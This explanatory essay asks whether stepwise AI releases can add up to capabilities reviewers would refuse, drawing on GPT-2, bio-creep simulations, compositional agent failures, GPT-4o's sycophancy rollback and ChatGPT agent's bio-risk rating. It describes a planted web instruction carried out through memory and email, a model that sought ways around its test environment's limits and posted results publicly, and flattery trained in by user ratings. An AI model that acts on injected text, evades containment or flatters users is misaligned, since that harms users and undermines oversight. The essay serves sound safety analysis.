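# Can AI products released in steps add up to a capability that would have been refused at once, and do developers' release reviews catch it?

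## What is the worry, and what counts as a release?

An AI product such as a chat assistant consists of a model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce more of it), the tools and data the model can reach, and the rules about who may use it. Developers usually release these in steps. They might release a model, then an update, then a search tool, then open access to more users, and someone inside the company decides on each change as it comes up. The worry is that each decision can be reasonable while the finished product does something the same people would have refused if it had been proposed all at once.

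In January, a hypothetical assistant can only answer questions from what it learned in training. In March, the developer lets it read web pages. The reviewers worry that it will repeat false claims from unreliable sites, so they add source links and approve the change. In June, it gets a memory that keeps notes on the user between conversations. The reviewers worry about privacy, and a delete button resolves their concern. In September, it gets permission to send email and pay bills from the user's accounts. The reviewers worry about mistaken purchases, so they cap the payments and approve the change.

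By October, a stranger can plant an instruction on a web page, and the assistant may read it, keep it in its notes for weeks and then carry it out from someone else's email account. Web access, memory and email permission could not produce this separately. It is a *joint capability*, an ability that appears only when several components are present together. Each review addressed a sensible concern about one component, but nobody was responsible for reviewing the combination.

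In September the reviewers compared the new assistant with August's, which was their *baseline*. The risk that the new assistant added over that baseline is the *marginal risk*, as opposed to the total risk. Developers can pick other baselines, such as rivals' products or the tools of some fixed year. The *accumulated change* is everything that has changed since the last full safety assessment, which for this assistant was in January.

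Researchers have described a similar pattern in other settings. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about a model that works alone for long periods, OpenAI warned that "each step can look acceptable on its own" while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that a user's judgement may narrow over months of conversation with an assistant even if every reply passes inspection. These two cases concern a model's actions and a user's conversations, so neither is evidence about releases. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), on systems that modify themselves, is closer to the subject. It distinguishes between measuring one version, one accepted update and the whole run of updates. A check on any single update can miss a gradual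 decline that shows up over the whole run.

### What can change

A *release* is any change to what users or staff can do with an AI product. Everyday usage is narrower, and *Staged release*, a blog post on the practice discussed below, uses the word only for use outside the company. The definition here includes staff because a capable model can do damage before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) accordingly describes three stages (research, use by employees, use by outsiders) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next.

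A release changes one or more of three things. The most obvious is the model itself, which changes when a developer introduces a new one or trains an old one further.

Developers can also change what the model has access to, such as tools, stored memories, company files and the open web. These changes can be easy to overlook because the model itself stays the same. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agent safety, lists prompt templates, tool definitions, memory policies and searchable document collections among the things developers update without changing the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The survey recommends checking these updates before release too.

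The last thing a release can change is who may use the product and under which safeguards. A *safeguard* is a measure that keeps a capability from causing harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, or limiting access. Loosening one is a release even if nobody has built anything new. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes a six-level scale of access, from fully closed systems, through models that users reach over the developer's servers, to systems that anybody can download with all their components. More open access lets outsiders study the system more but gives the developer less control. For example, a developer can revoke access to a model on its own servers but not to a downloaded copy.

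### How developers decide

Most large developers now have a *safety framework*, a published policy on how they test for severe risks and how they respond to the results. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve frameworks that existed in early 2025. Nine set *capability thresholds*, stated levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop. Eight gave conditions for halting deployment. Seven addressed *elicitation*, testers' use of tools, prompts and settings to bring out the most a model can do; if elicitation is weak, the model looks safer than it is.

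OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. A system at High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at Critical also needs them during development. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, which it did in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the designation means that "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The condition about tools and access matters for step-by-step releases because it means that a dangerous ability depends partly on what the developer has connected to the model.

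The *release review* is the internal process that applies the framework's policy to a particular change. A *review trigger* is the condition under which a change must get a new safety assessment, and its wording varies between frameworks. Outsiders learn the result mostly from a *system card*, the report a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and safeguards. Some developers also write a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats it as unsettled whether safety cases suit a technology that changes this fast. The doubt is understandable, because once a developer adds a tool or a new group of users, the system is no longer in the setting the safety case describes.

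### Where releasing in steps came from

Staged release can be traced to GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but declined to release. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributed this to concern about misuse, including misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. The company published a model about 8% of the size instead. It called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI changed its position in May and began to release larger and larger versions, leading up to the full one. The stated purpose was to give people time to examine each model and assess its effects before the next stage.

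| 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score of its text (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, who asked people how credible they found the text from each model. OpenAI reported the scores in November, when it released the full model.

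New information did emerge between stages. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Software for detecting machine-written text had an accuracy in the low to mid 90s per cent, and OpenAI thought a usable detector would need at least 99.9%. The last release was not yet settled, and OpenAI wrote that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the August model, could change the plan.

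In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, although one partner had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also said it was "more inclined" to release the full model because its text was only slightly more credible than the August model's. The full model scored 0.19 points higher on credibility than the August model, but 0.84 points higher than the May model. So the first staged release in the field was already justified partly by a small increase over the previous release.

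OpenAI's release of the full GPT-2 looks more like a decision based on what it had learned than a case of a model slipping through in steps. OpenAI refused to release the full model in February because of a fear that nobody had yet tested, and nine months of evidence made that fear look less serious. It had also shared the full model with outside partners since May, so people were studying it well before the final release.

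OpenAI has since described the GPT-2 release differently. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* presents GPT-2 as an example of an older approach of "outsized caution". The company now favors "iterative deployment", which means learning how to make the next system safe from real use of the current one. Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety* reported that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and a co-author of the May 2019 update, accused the company of rewriting history. The 2019 documents mostly support him. OpenAI's approach in February was simply to withhold, but from May on it released, watched and then released more.

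### Why developers still do it

The basic case for staged release is that early use reveals faults while few people are exposed to them. The best recent example is the long-running model mentioned above. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff monitored access to it, and it misbehaved in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. Earlier models stopped when they hit the limits of their test environment, but this one kept looking for a way around them. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited use. OpenAI is reporting its own success here, and the containment was imperfect, since in one run the model posted its results on a public site, but discovering these faults through a wide launch would have been worse.

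*Staged release* distinguishes three forms of staging: releasing a weaker version first, admitting a small number of users first, and switching off some functions at first. These correspond roughly to the three things a release can change. OpenAI used the second form, *staged access*, in November 2026, when it gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to selected customers of its programme for authorised security work. It planned to admit the programme's other approved customers over the following weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI also first limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the US government's request.

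Staged release works only if the developer uses the time between stages and keeps control of the model during it. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developer meant to offer access through its own servers before publishing the model. The model leaked after 12 days. She notes that solid research on a system's social effects usually takes at least weeks, and sometimes years.

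*Staged release* gives a different reason for scepticism. Few releases advance much on the one before, so there is little need to phase in the change, and a developer that tested and monitored properly would hardly need stages. The post adds that no developer seemed to be doing all of that well. The argument seems right to me for any single release, but it does not address the combined effect of twenty small advances. The post also makes an exception for the time when fairly small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. With Astra at Critical, that time has arguably come in cybersecurity.

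### Drift and design

A product that nobody would have approved as a whole can come about in two ways. In *unplanned accumulation*, each team improves its own part, each reviewer judges what they are given, and no one plans the combined result. The invented assistant is an example. In a *sequence split on purpose*, someone expects reviewers to refuse the end product and divides it so that reviewers never see it as one proposal.

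A developer can plan a release in steps in good faith. OpenAI planned the later GPT-2 releases, but it named the full model as the goal and let outsiders study it. In a deliberate split, the planner hides the goal from the people who would refuse it. A less clear case is a team that proposes small changes because it has noticed that they get through faster. This still counts as unplanned as long as nobody is working towards a product they expect reviewers to reject.

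Drift and deliberate splitting can look identical from outside, since both produce a series of approved releases, so intent can't be inferred from the releases alone. They also call for different remedies. Assigning someone to add up the changes may be enough to deal with drift. But a person who splits a product on purpose knows the review triggers, can size each step to stay under them, and can write documents that describe each step truthfully but omit the plan.

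### The test, and why it is hard to apply

Whether reviewers would have refused a product if it had been proposed all at once is a hypothetical question, because nobody made that decision. To answer it, we can imagine the same reviewers applying the same standard to a single proposal containing every change since the product's last full assessment. If they would have refused that proposal but approved each change separately, the stepwise release let through something the standard was meant to stop.

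Nobody reviewed the combined release, so whoever reconstructs a verdict has to use judgment. If January's reviewers had been shown October's assistant, they might have refused it outright, or they might have approved it with one more safeguard, such as a rule that the assistant never acts on instructions it finds on web pages. People who already know that something went wrong will be quick to say they would have refused.

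The answer also depends on what the imagined reviewers know. GPT-2 is a rare documented case in which a developer refused to release a model and later approved the same model, and it had reasonable grounds for changing its mind. In a fair version of the test, the reviewers would therefore know everything learned along the way, but would still judge the end product against the level of risk they had originally agreed to accept.

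This test is easier to apply where a developer has written down its limit and enforces it. Developers do sometimes refuse a release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization", and released a successor nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). With a fixed limit like this, a reviewer can test the whole current product, including all its tools, permissions and users, against the limit. The result then doesn't depend on the number of steps, their order or anyone's intention in choosing them, as it can when a reviewer asks only whether the latest change is a reasonable next step.

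## How can releases that are each acceptable add up to one that is not?

Acceptable releases can add up to an unacceptable one in two ways. Risk can rise by small amounts, each within what reviewers tolerate for a single release. Or it can stay flat until one release supplies the last missing piece of a capability that depends on several releases together. Reviewers miss these for different reasons, so a remedy for one doesn't necessarily work for the other.

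### Small increases

Suppose a developer can measure a product's risk in units and has decided never to offer a product above 10. Its reviewers compare each release with the one before and approve it if it adds no more than 2 units. The product starts at zero, and six releases add 1.8 units each. The reviewers approve all six, and the product ends at 10.8 units, above the developer's limit.

| Release | Total risk | Compared with previous release (tolerance 2) | Compared with fixed ceiling (10) |
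|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | approve | approve |
| 2 | 3.6 | approve | approve |
| 3 | 5.4 | approve | approve |
| 4 | 7.2 | approve | approve |
| 5 | 9.0 | approve | approve |
| 6 | 10.8 | approve | refuse |

Reviewers who measure only the latest step get 1.8 every time, while those who measure from the fixed starting point see the total and refuse the sixth release.

A smaller tolerance only delays the problem. With a tolerance of 0.5, a developer that adds 0.5 each time goes over 10 at the 21st release. The reviewers could instead halve the tolerance with each release, allowing 2 units, then 1, then 0.5 and so on. The total then never goes above 4, but only because these tolerances amount to a fixed ceiling of 4.

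Real risks don't come in units and may not add up so neatly. Two features that help with the same kind of misuse may add less risk together than the sum of their separate risks. It would then take more releases to reach the limit, but reviewers who never look at the total would still not notice when the releases reached it.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of research on AI risks, describes this buildup of risk as a "boiling frog" scenario. It proposes setting a stable limit for tolerable risk before measuring marginal risk. Marginal risk is still worth measuring. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model that can only do what cheap, accessible tools already do adds very little risk.

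Medical researchers call this pattern *bio-creep*. It arises in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If drug B passes against drug A, and drug C passes against drug B, then C may be worse than A by almost twice the margin, without anyone having compared C with A. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin partly on the trials that originally compared the older drug with a placebo.

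Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated bio-creep in updates to software that classified patients as ill or healthy. They tracked its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identified) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it cleared). An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than 0.05. The simulated manufacturer proposed updates that each lowered one measure by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125. It alternated which measure got worse, so every pair of updates left the software slightly worse on both.

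| Approval rule | Versions approved, including the original (average) | Final specificity | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow no updates | 1.0 | 0.787 | 0.788 |
| Compare with the original version | 2.2 | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Compare with every earlier approved version | 2.0 | 0.781 | 0.778 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 9.9 | 0.719 | 0.715 |

Under the last rule, the software ended up about 0.07 worse on both measures. A single update was allowed to be at most 0.05 worse, so on average the final version would have failed a direct comparison with the original. Feng and colleagues designed this series of updates to cause bio-creep, so the simulation shows that it can happen but not how often.

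Another of their simulations shows a weakness of fixed baselines. The proposed updates got better for fifteen rounds, then alternately worse and better for ten rounds at a time. The original version had a specificity of 0.697. Software that had to match only the original finished at 0.749, while software that had to match the last approved version finished at 0.801. The original was so weak that later versions could lose much of their improvement and still pass.

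A fixed limit on an AI product's risk has the same weakness. If a developer's safeguards improve until the product is well below the limit, the developer can later let them deteriorate without failing a review. Comparing each release with earlier releases as well as the limit would prevent this. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, the rule that compared each update with every earlier approved version did well in both cases.

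But comparisons between versions can't replace the limit. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that some approval methods control errors only relative to the best available sequence of updates, and even that sequence could be arbitrarily poor.

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a similar problem in "The puzzle of the self-torturer" (1990). He imagined a man wearing a device that delivers an electric current. Each week the man can turn the current up by one step, too small to feel, and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. Every step seems worth taking, yet he ends up in so much pain that he would give back all the money to return to zero. Quinn argued that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will look attractive when he gets there. A fixed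 ceiling is a stopping point of this kind.

### A missing piece

Suppose a harmful ability needs three components, A, B and C. In the invented assistant, these were web access, memory and permission to send email.

The developer releases A, and testers find nothing wrong. It releases B, and they find nothing wrong with B alone or with A and B together. They test C only on its own, find nothing wrong and approve it, but the product now has the harmful ability. Adding up the results of the separate tests would not have revealed this, because each result was zero.

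C is no worse than A or B. If the developer had released C first and A last, A would have completed the set, so reviewers who look for a single dangerous component won't find one.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, found such combinations in AI agents even though nobody had tried to create them. A harness is the software around a model that controls its memory, instructions and tools. Some agents now update their own harness as they work. In the paper's simplest example, one update adds Bob to a group that can access stored bank accounts, and another adds an account to the store. Bob can get into that account only if both updates are made.

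For each pair of updates, the researchers ran the agent with neither update, with each one alone and with both. They kept a pair only if the original agent was safe and if, with either update alone, it stayed safe and could still do its job. Then they checked whether the two updates together caused a safety violation. They tested groups of three the same way.

| Test suite | Pairs that failed together | Triples that failed together |
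|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 (14%) | 15 of 138 (11%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18%) | not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

The results for triples are more worrying. The researchers included a triple only if every pair within it was safe, so a reviewer who tested all the pairs would have missed all 18 failures.

These percentages don't measure how often real products fail. The researchers assembled the combinations themselves, used a single model (Qwen3-32B) and did not set out to estimate how common the failures are. They also studied updates that agents make to themselves, which would usually get less scrutiny than a developer's releases. But the experiment does show that ordinary updates can cause the problem without an attacker.

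### What the formal results prove

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves in general that safe parts can make an unsafe whole. He represents a product as a set of capabilities, with rules under which a product that has all of certain capabilities also gains another. Applying the rules until they add nothing new gives the set's *closure*, which is everything the product can do. A product is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

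The theorem is that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is unsafe. The proof is a single example with two harmless capabilities, *u* and *v*, a forbidden capability *f*, and one rule, that *u* and *v* together give *f*:

- closure of {*u*} = {*u*}, which is safe
- closure of {*v*} = {*v*}, which is safe
- closure of {*u*, *v*} = {*u*, *v*, *f*}, which is unsafe

For acceptable releases to add up to an unacceptable one, at least one rule for gaining a capability must require two or more other capabilities at once. If every rule required only one, anything the combined product could do would follow from one part or the other, and reviewers could safely check the parts separately.

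Spera also looked at how common such rules are and found that 42.6% of 900 records of AI agents using several tools contained at least one step that needed several capabilities together. This figure measures how often tools depend on each other, not how often they combine into something dangerous. Spera had results from only two of the four datasets he planned to use.

Spera works for a company and describes a provisional patent on the method, so he has an interest in the result. But readers can check the theorem by hand, and he doesn't claim to have discovered the phenomenon. Security researchers have studied for decades how people combine harmless privileges into harmful ones.

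The paper's title is too sweeping if read as a claim about all systems. *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (2025) proves that a computer program built from safe modules is also safe if the modules keep to stated safety interfaces, which specify what each module assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return.

For the invented assistant, an interface might guarantee that the email tool acts only on instructions the user typed, which would prevent the harmful combination. But this guarantee is hard to enforce, because the model receives the user's instructions and the text of web pages as one stream of words and may confuse them.

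### Testing every combination

If reviewers can't rely on tests of the parts, they might try to test every combination. A product with 20 features has 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,576 combinations of any size. If each test took an hour and testers ran them one after another, the pairs would take eight days, the triples nearly seven weeks and all the combinations about 120 years. Adding a 21st feature would double that to about 240 years.

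Agents that update themselves have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues count combinations across three kinds of component: memories, prompts or skills, and tools. If there are *n* of each, and a combination contains two or three components of different kinds, there are 3*n*² + *n*³ combinations. For *n* = 20 that is 9,200, and a single new memory adds 440.

Reviewers can avoid most of this work by testing the product the developer intends to release. In Spera's model, every part of a safe product is also safe, because adding a capability never removes another one. If the product with all 20 features passes, its million smaller combinations pass too. Rechecking the product after each addition also takes little computation in the model, since the amount grows roughly in proportion to the number of capabilities and rules.

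Safeguards are an exception. A product may be more dangerous without its monitoring system, even though it has fewer components, so reviewers learn little about that risk from testing the whole product. They therefore have to treat removing a safeguard as a change to the product and test the result.

Spera also claims that recognising a minimal unsafe combination, one that becomes safe if any member is removed, is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method is known. This looks like a mistake, because under his definition a reviewer can check a combination by computing its closure once, and then again with each member left out in turn. Listing every minimal unsafe combination may still take a very long time, because there can be so many.

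### Why the order doesn't matter

The best reply to this worry is that a good enough review would prevent the problem. If a developer starts with a product below the ceiling and adds to it one release at a time until it rises above the ceiling, one version must be the first above it. Reviewers who test that whole version against the ceiling will refuse it.

That is why the size and order of the steps, and the intention behind them, make no difference. The refused release is the one that takes the total over 10 in the case of small increases, and whichever of A, B and C comes last in the case of a joint capability.

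The order can still affect which features reach users. Suppose three features add 6, 5 and 4 units. If the developer proposes them in that order, reviewers approve the first, refuse the second because it would bring the total to 11, and approve the third. If it proposes the 5-unit and 4-unit features first, reviewers approve both and refuse the 6-unit one. A developer could therefore order its releases to favour the features it wants most, but the total stays within 10 in either case.

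A review needs both a fixed ceiling and a test of the whole product:

| | Judge only the latest step | Judge the total against a fixed ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| **Test the parts separately** | misses small increases and joint capabilities | catches small increases if someone adds them up; misses joint capabilities |
| **Test the whole product** | catches a joint capability if the jump exceeds the tolerance; misses small increases | catches both |

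So a developer can fix half of its review process and still miss an unacceptable capability. It will miss a slow rise in risk if it tests the whole product thoroughly but asks only whether it is much worse than last month's version. Even with a strict ceiling on risk, it will miss a capability that appears only when the parts are combined if it tests them separately and adds up the results.

### What the argument needs

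The argument is valid, but it describes an ideal review. It works only under five conditions.

1. Someone reviews every change that could take the product over the ceiling. In the example, reviewers could skip the fourth release without harm because the fifth review measures the total anyway. If they skip the sixth, the product stays above the ceiling until the next review. They don't know in advance which release will cross the line, so they can't safely choose which ones to skip.

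2. Reviewers test the whole product, with the tools, stored information, permissions and safeguards that its users will have. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, accordingly recommend that evaluations cover interactions between capabilities and between models.

3. The ceiling and the starting point stay where they are. If managers raise the ceiling to 11 when the sixth release is due, it passes. New evidence can justify a higher ceiling, as it arguably did for GPT-2, but the developer should make that decision separately from the release that needs it.

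4. The test can detect the harm. If it underestimates risk by 10%, a product at 10.8 appears to be at 9.72 and passes. Raman and colleagues recommend thresholds with a margin of safety for this reason. A working limit of 9 would have caught this product.

5. Reviewers count what outsiders can add, including tools that customers connect and further training by people who download the model.

Detection is probably the hardest condition to satisfy, even when reviewers test the whole product. Zhang and colleagues tried an existing method that re-evaluates the whole harness after updates. It missed 12 of the 43 failures that pairs of updates had caused and prevented the rest. Such a test can reveal a dangerous combination only if a trial run happens to bring the relevant components together. In the bank example, a tester who never asks the agent to do anything for Bob will not see the problem.

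Checking every action before the agent carried it out prevented 42 of the 43 failures but added 80 to 140 seconds to each task. The researchers' method keeps a map of which components might interact and checks an action only when it brings such components together. It prevented 40 of the 43 failures and added 20 to 33 seconds. These checks run while people are using the product, so they can catch some of what a release review misses, but they can't show beforehand that a release is safe.

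Repeated attempts make detection harder still. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unacceptable product 20% of the time. If the developer makes trivial changes and resubmits it, and each test is an independent draw, the chance that it passes within five attempts is 67%. This can happen unintentionally, because a team that fixes small faults after each refusal is also making repeated attempts. Reviewers can guard against this by requiring stronger evidence after each failure. Feng and colleagues use a statistical version of this idea, limiting the total chance of error over a period and dividing it among the tests.

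They also concede that their rules can't control errors indefinitely without blocking too many good updates. They suggest quick automatic checks for routine updates and a full analysis by experts every couple of years. This split makes sense for AI products too, but two years between expert reviews is much too long for a product that gains a new tool every few months.

The condition about outsiders is different because the developer may never hear about the change that completes the harmful combination. If the product contains A and B, and anyone can supply C, testing the product as shipped won't reveal the harmful combination. Spera's model partly addresses this by identifying each single missing capability that would unlock something new, a set he calls the near-miss frontier. Reviewers could list the capabilities that would unlock something forbidden and ask who can supply them. The list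 won't include combinations missing two or more pieces.

### Releases that nobody can take back

Even a review that meets all five conditions can stop only the next release. By the time reviewers refuse C, the public already has A and B. If A or B runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can withdraw it or add a safeguard, but that doesn't undo what users have already done.

A developer that has published a model's *weights* (its parameters) doesn't have these options. It also can't monitor how people use the model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people were downloading one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, more than 3 million times a month. Anyone with a copy can switch off its safeguards.

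A release of this kind therefore needs stricter conditions. Suppose the developer in the first example publishes the model's weights after the fifth release, when the total is 9.0. The product is within the limit, and the reviewers have made no mistake by their own standard. If an outsider then builds a tool that adds 1.8 units, the total reaches 10.8 without another review. Refusing the developer's own sixth release would not prevent this.

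Before it publishes a model's weights, the developer has to leave room under its ceiling for what others are likely to add. If it expects outsiders to add up to 3 units, it should not publish weights for any version above 7. In the example, it could publish the third version, at 5.4, but not the fourth, at 7.2, even though it could safely offer the fourth on its own servers. The estimate of 3 units is uncertain, and if it is too low, the developer can't fix the mistake by recalling the model.

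## Has this happened at AI companies?

Three well-documented cases come close. None clearly shows reviewers approving in steps a severe capability that they would have refused at once, though the third is debatable. In April 2025, OpenAI combined training changes that had each looked fine, and the resulting model was so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. In July 2025, OpenAI decided that several small gains in its models' biology ability might together have crossed a threshold. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back models that were unusually good at hacking, then widened access over several months.

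Most of the evidence comes from the developers, who could not have reported a dangerous combination that got through without anyone at the company noticing.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2025, went wrong. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For an update, staff often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated that model before launch.

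Some of these changes affect a stage of training called reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several *reward signals* score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might track whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The relative weight of these signals affects how the finished model behaves.

The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that "had looked beneficial individually" may together have weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy* (excessive flattery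 and agreement).

| Review stage | What it covered | What it showed in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness, on fixed sets of questions | generally good results |
| Expert testing | how the model feels to experienced staff | some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about topics such as suicide and health | nothing on sycophancy, because no test covered it |
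| Trial with a small group of users | ratings, preferences and usage | users seemed to like the model |

OpenAI also checks for severe risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, but only in models that might be at the frontier of ability.

OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had told the expert testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company therefore had to weigh good numbers against a vague sense of unease. It launched because of the numbers, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

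The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that there were problems with the model's behavior. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), which greatly reduced the problems. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports from users. In one, ChatGPT endorsed a person's decision to stop taking medication. In another, it said it was proud of a person who had stopped taking medication and reported hearing radio signals through the walls. OpenAI estimated that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of such responses could reach many vulnerable people. The brief also describes more serious cases, including a death, but does not link them to the April version.

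#### Was it the combination?

The sycophancy in OpenAI's model may have built up across several changes, but OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't establish this. The separate changes looked beneficial on tests that didn't measure sycophancy. Each might have made the model a little more sycophantic, or the thumbs-up signal alone might have caused most of the problem. To find out, OpenAI would need to measure sycophancy with each change alone and then with all of them together, as Zhang and colleagues did for safety violations. The post-mortem contains no such comparison.

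Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer quoted by Georgetown Law, gave a partly competing explanation, saying the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. That would fit with how quickly a new system prompt helped, although a prompt can also suppress a tendency that came from training.

In any case, this was one release that combined several changes, so it isn't an example of a sequence of releases that reviewers failed to catch. The reviewers had the finished model and approved it, so they effectively accepted all the changes as a single proposal.

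OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, says they should not be sycophantic, so OpenAI should have rejected the release by its own written standard. But nobody had turned that rule into a test that could block a launch. Detection was the one condition that failed, out of the five for a reliable review.

The user trial was a particularly poor check because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn good ratings. Answers that charmed users into clicking thumbs-up would therefore score well in both training and the trial.

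#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a rough measure or a tester's judgement. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try new models first, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. It concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch". These are the right lessons, but Georgetown Law noted three months later that outsiders could not verify whether the company had acted on them.

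The rollback restored the previous GPT-4o, but sycophancy had been a known concern before the April update. If reviewers compare the next update with that version, they can establish only that sycophancy hasn't got worse.

This case is limited evidence about dangerous capabilities. Sycophancy is a behaviour that shows up in ordinary conversations, so users noticed it within days and posted examples. An ability to help with a cyberattack might not show up until somebody used it for one. Sycophancy also falls outside the capability thresholds in safety frameworks. According to the brief, OpenAI had dropped mass manipulation from its framework's pre-release risks ten days before the update.

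### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it combined two earlier products: deep research, which investigates a question over many steps and writes a report, and Operator, which uses websites on a person's behalf. It also had a terminal for running code and could connect to a user's other services, such as Google Drive. It used a new model from the same family as OpenAI's earlier o3.

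Each part was easy to justify, because many people want a research assistant or a tool that can fill in web forms. But Fortune (2025) reported that the combined product was the first that OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk. At that level, a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. It chose the High classification as a precaution because earlier models had already been close to the threshold and the new one was slightly better. In explaining the decision, OpenAI wrote that "considered in isolation, each recent increase in capability may appear minor," but that together such increases could take a model over the threshold.

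#### The model or the tools?

The test results suggest that combining the tools mattered a good deal, but OpenAI's explanation is about gradual progress in its models and doesn't treat the combination as a separate factor.

The clearest evidence is from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested a version of the agent trained not to refuse requests. The agent performed about as well as o3 on tasks that gained little from finding and comparing several sources, and better than o3 on tasks that did benefit. SecureBio thought this gave the agent some "qualitatively new capabilities" that would be useful to a malicious user.

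For example, SecureBio asked the agent 15 virology questions that o3 usually failed, and the agent failed them too. SecureBio then asked ten biology questions that depended on a thorough search of the literature. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Ten questions is a small sample, and SecureBio had picked ones that o3 usually got wrong, so the agent could score far above o3 but only slightly below it.

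An accident during testing also suggests that the new model had little advantage over o3 when it wasn't using its tools. Partway through, the agent seems to have stopped working in long chains of searches, reasoning and code, and begun answering after a single short step. Its scores on the questions it was working on at the time fell below o3's. This wasn't a planned experiment, and the fault may have affected other things too.

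Two virologists who spent about ten hours trying to misuse the agent noticed something similar. They could combine background knowledge, experimental design and practical help in one request more effectively than with earlier models. Each piece may have been available before, but users no longer had to put them together themselves.

OpenAI's own tests found smaller gains. The agent did no better than earlier models on 350 virology troubleshooting questions, even with browsing switched on. It scored higher than any other OpenAI model on finding errors in laboratory protocols, but below the experts. The baseline model, o3, could already browse the web, so it already had part of the combination.

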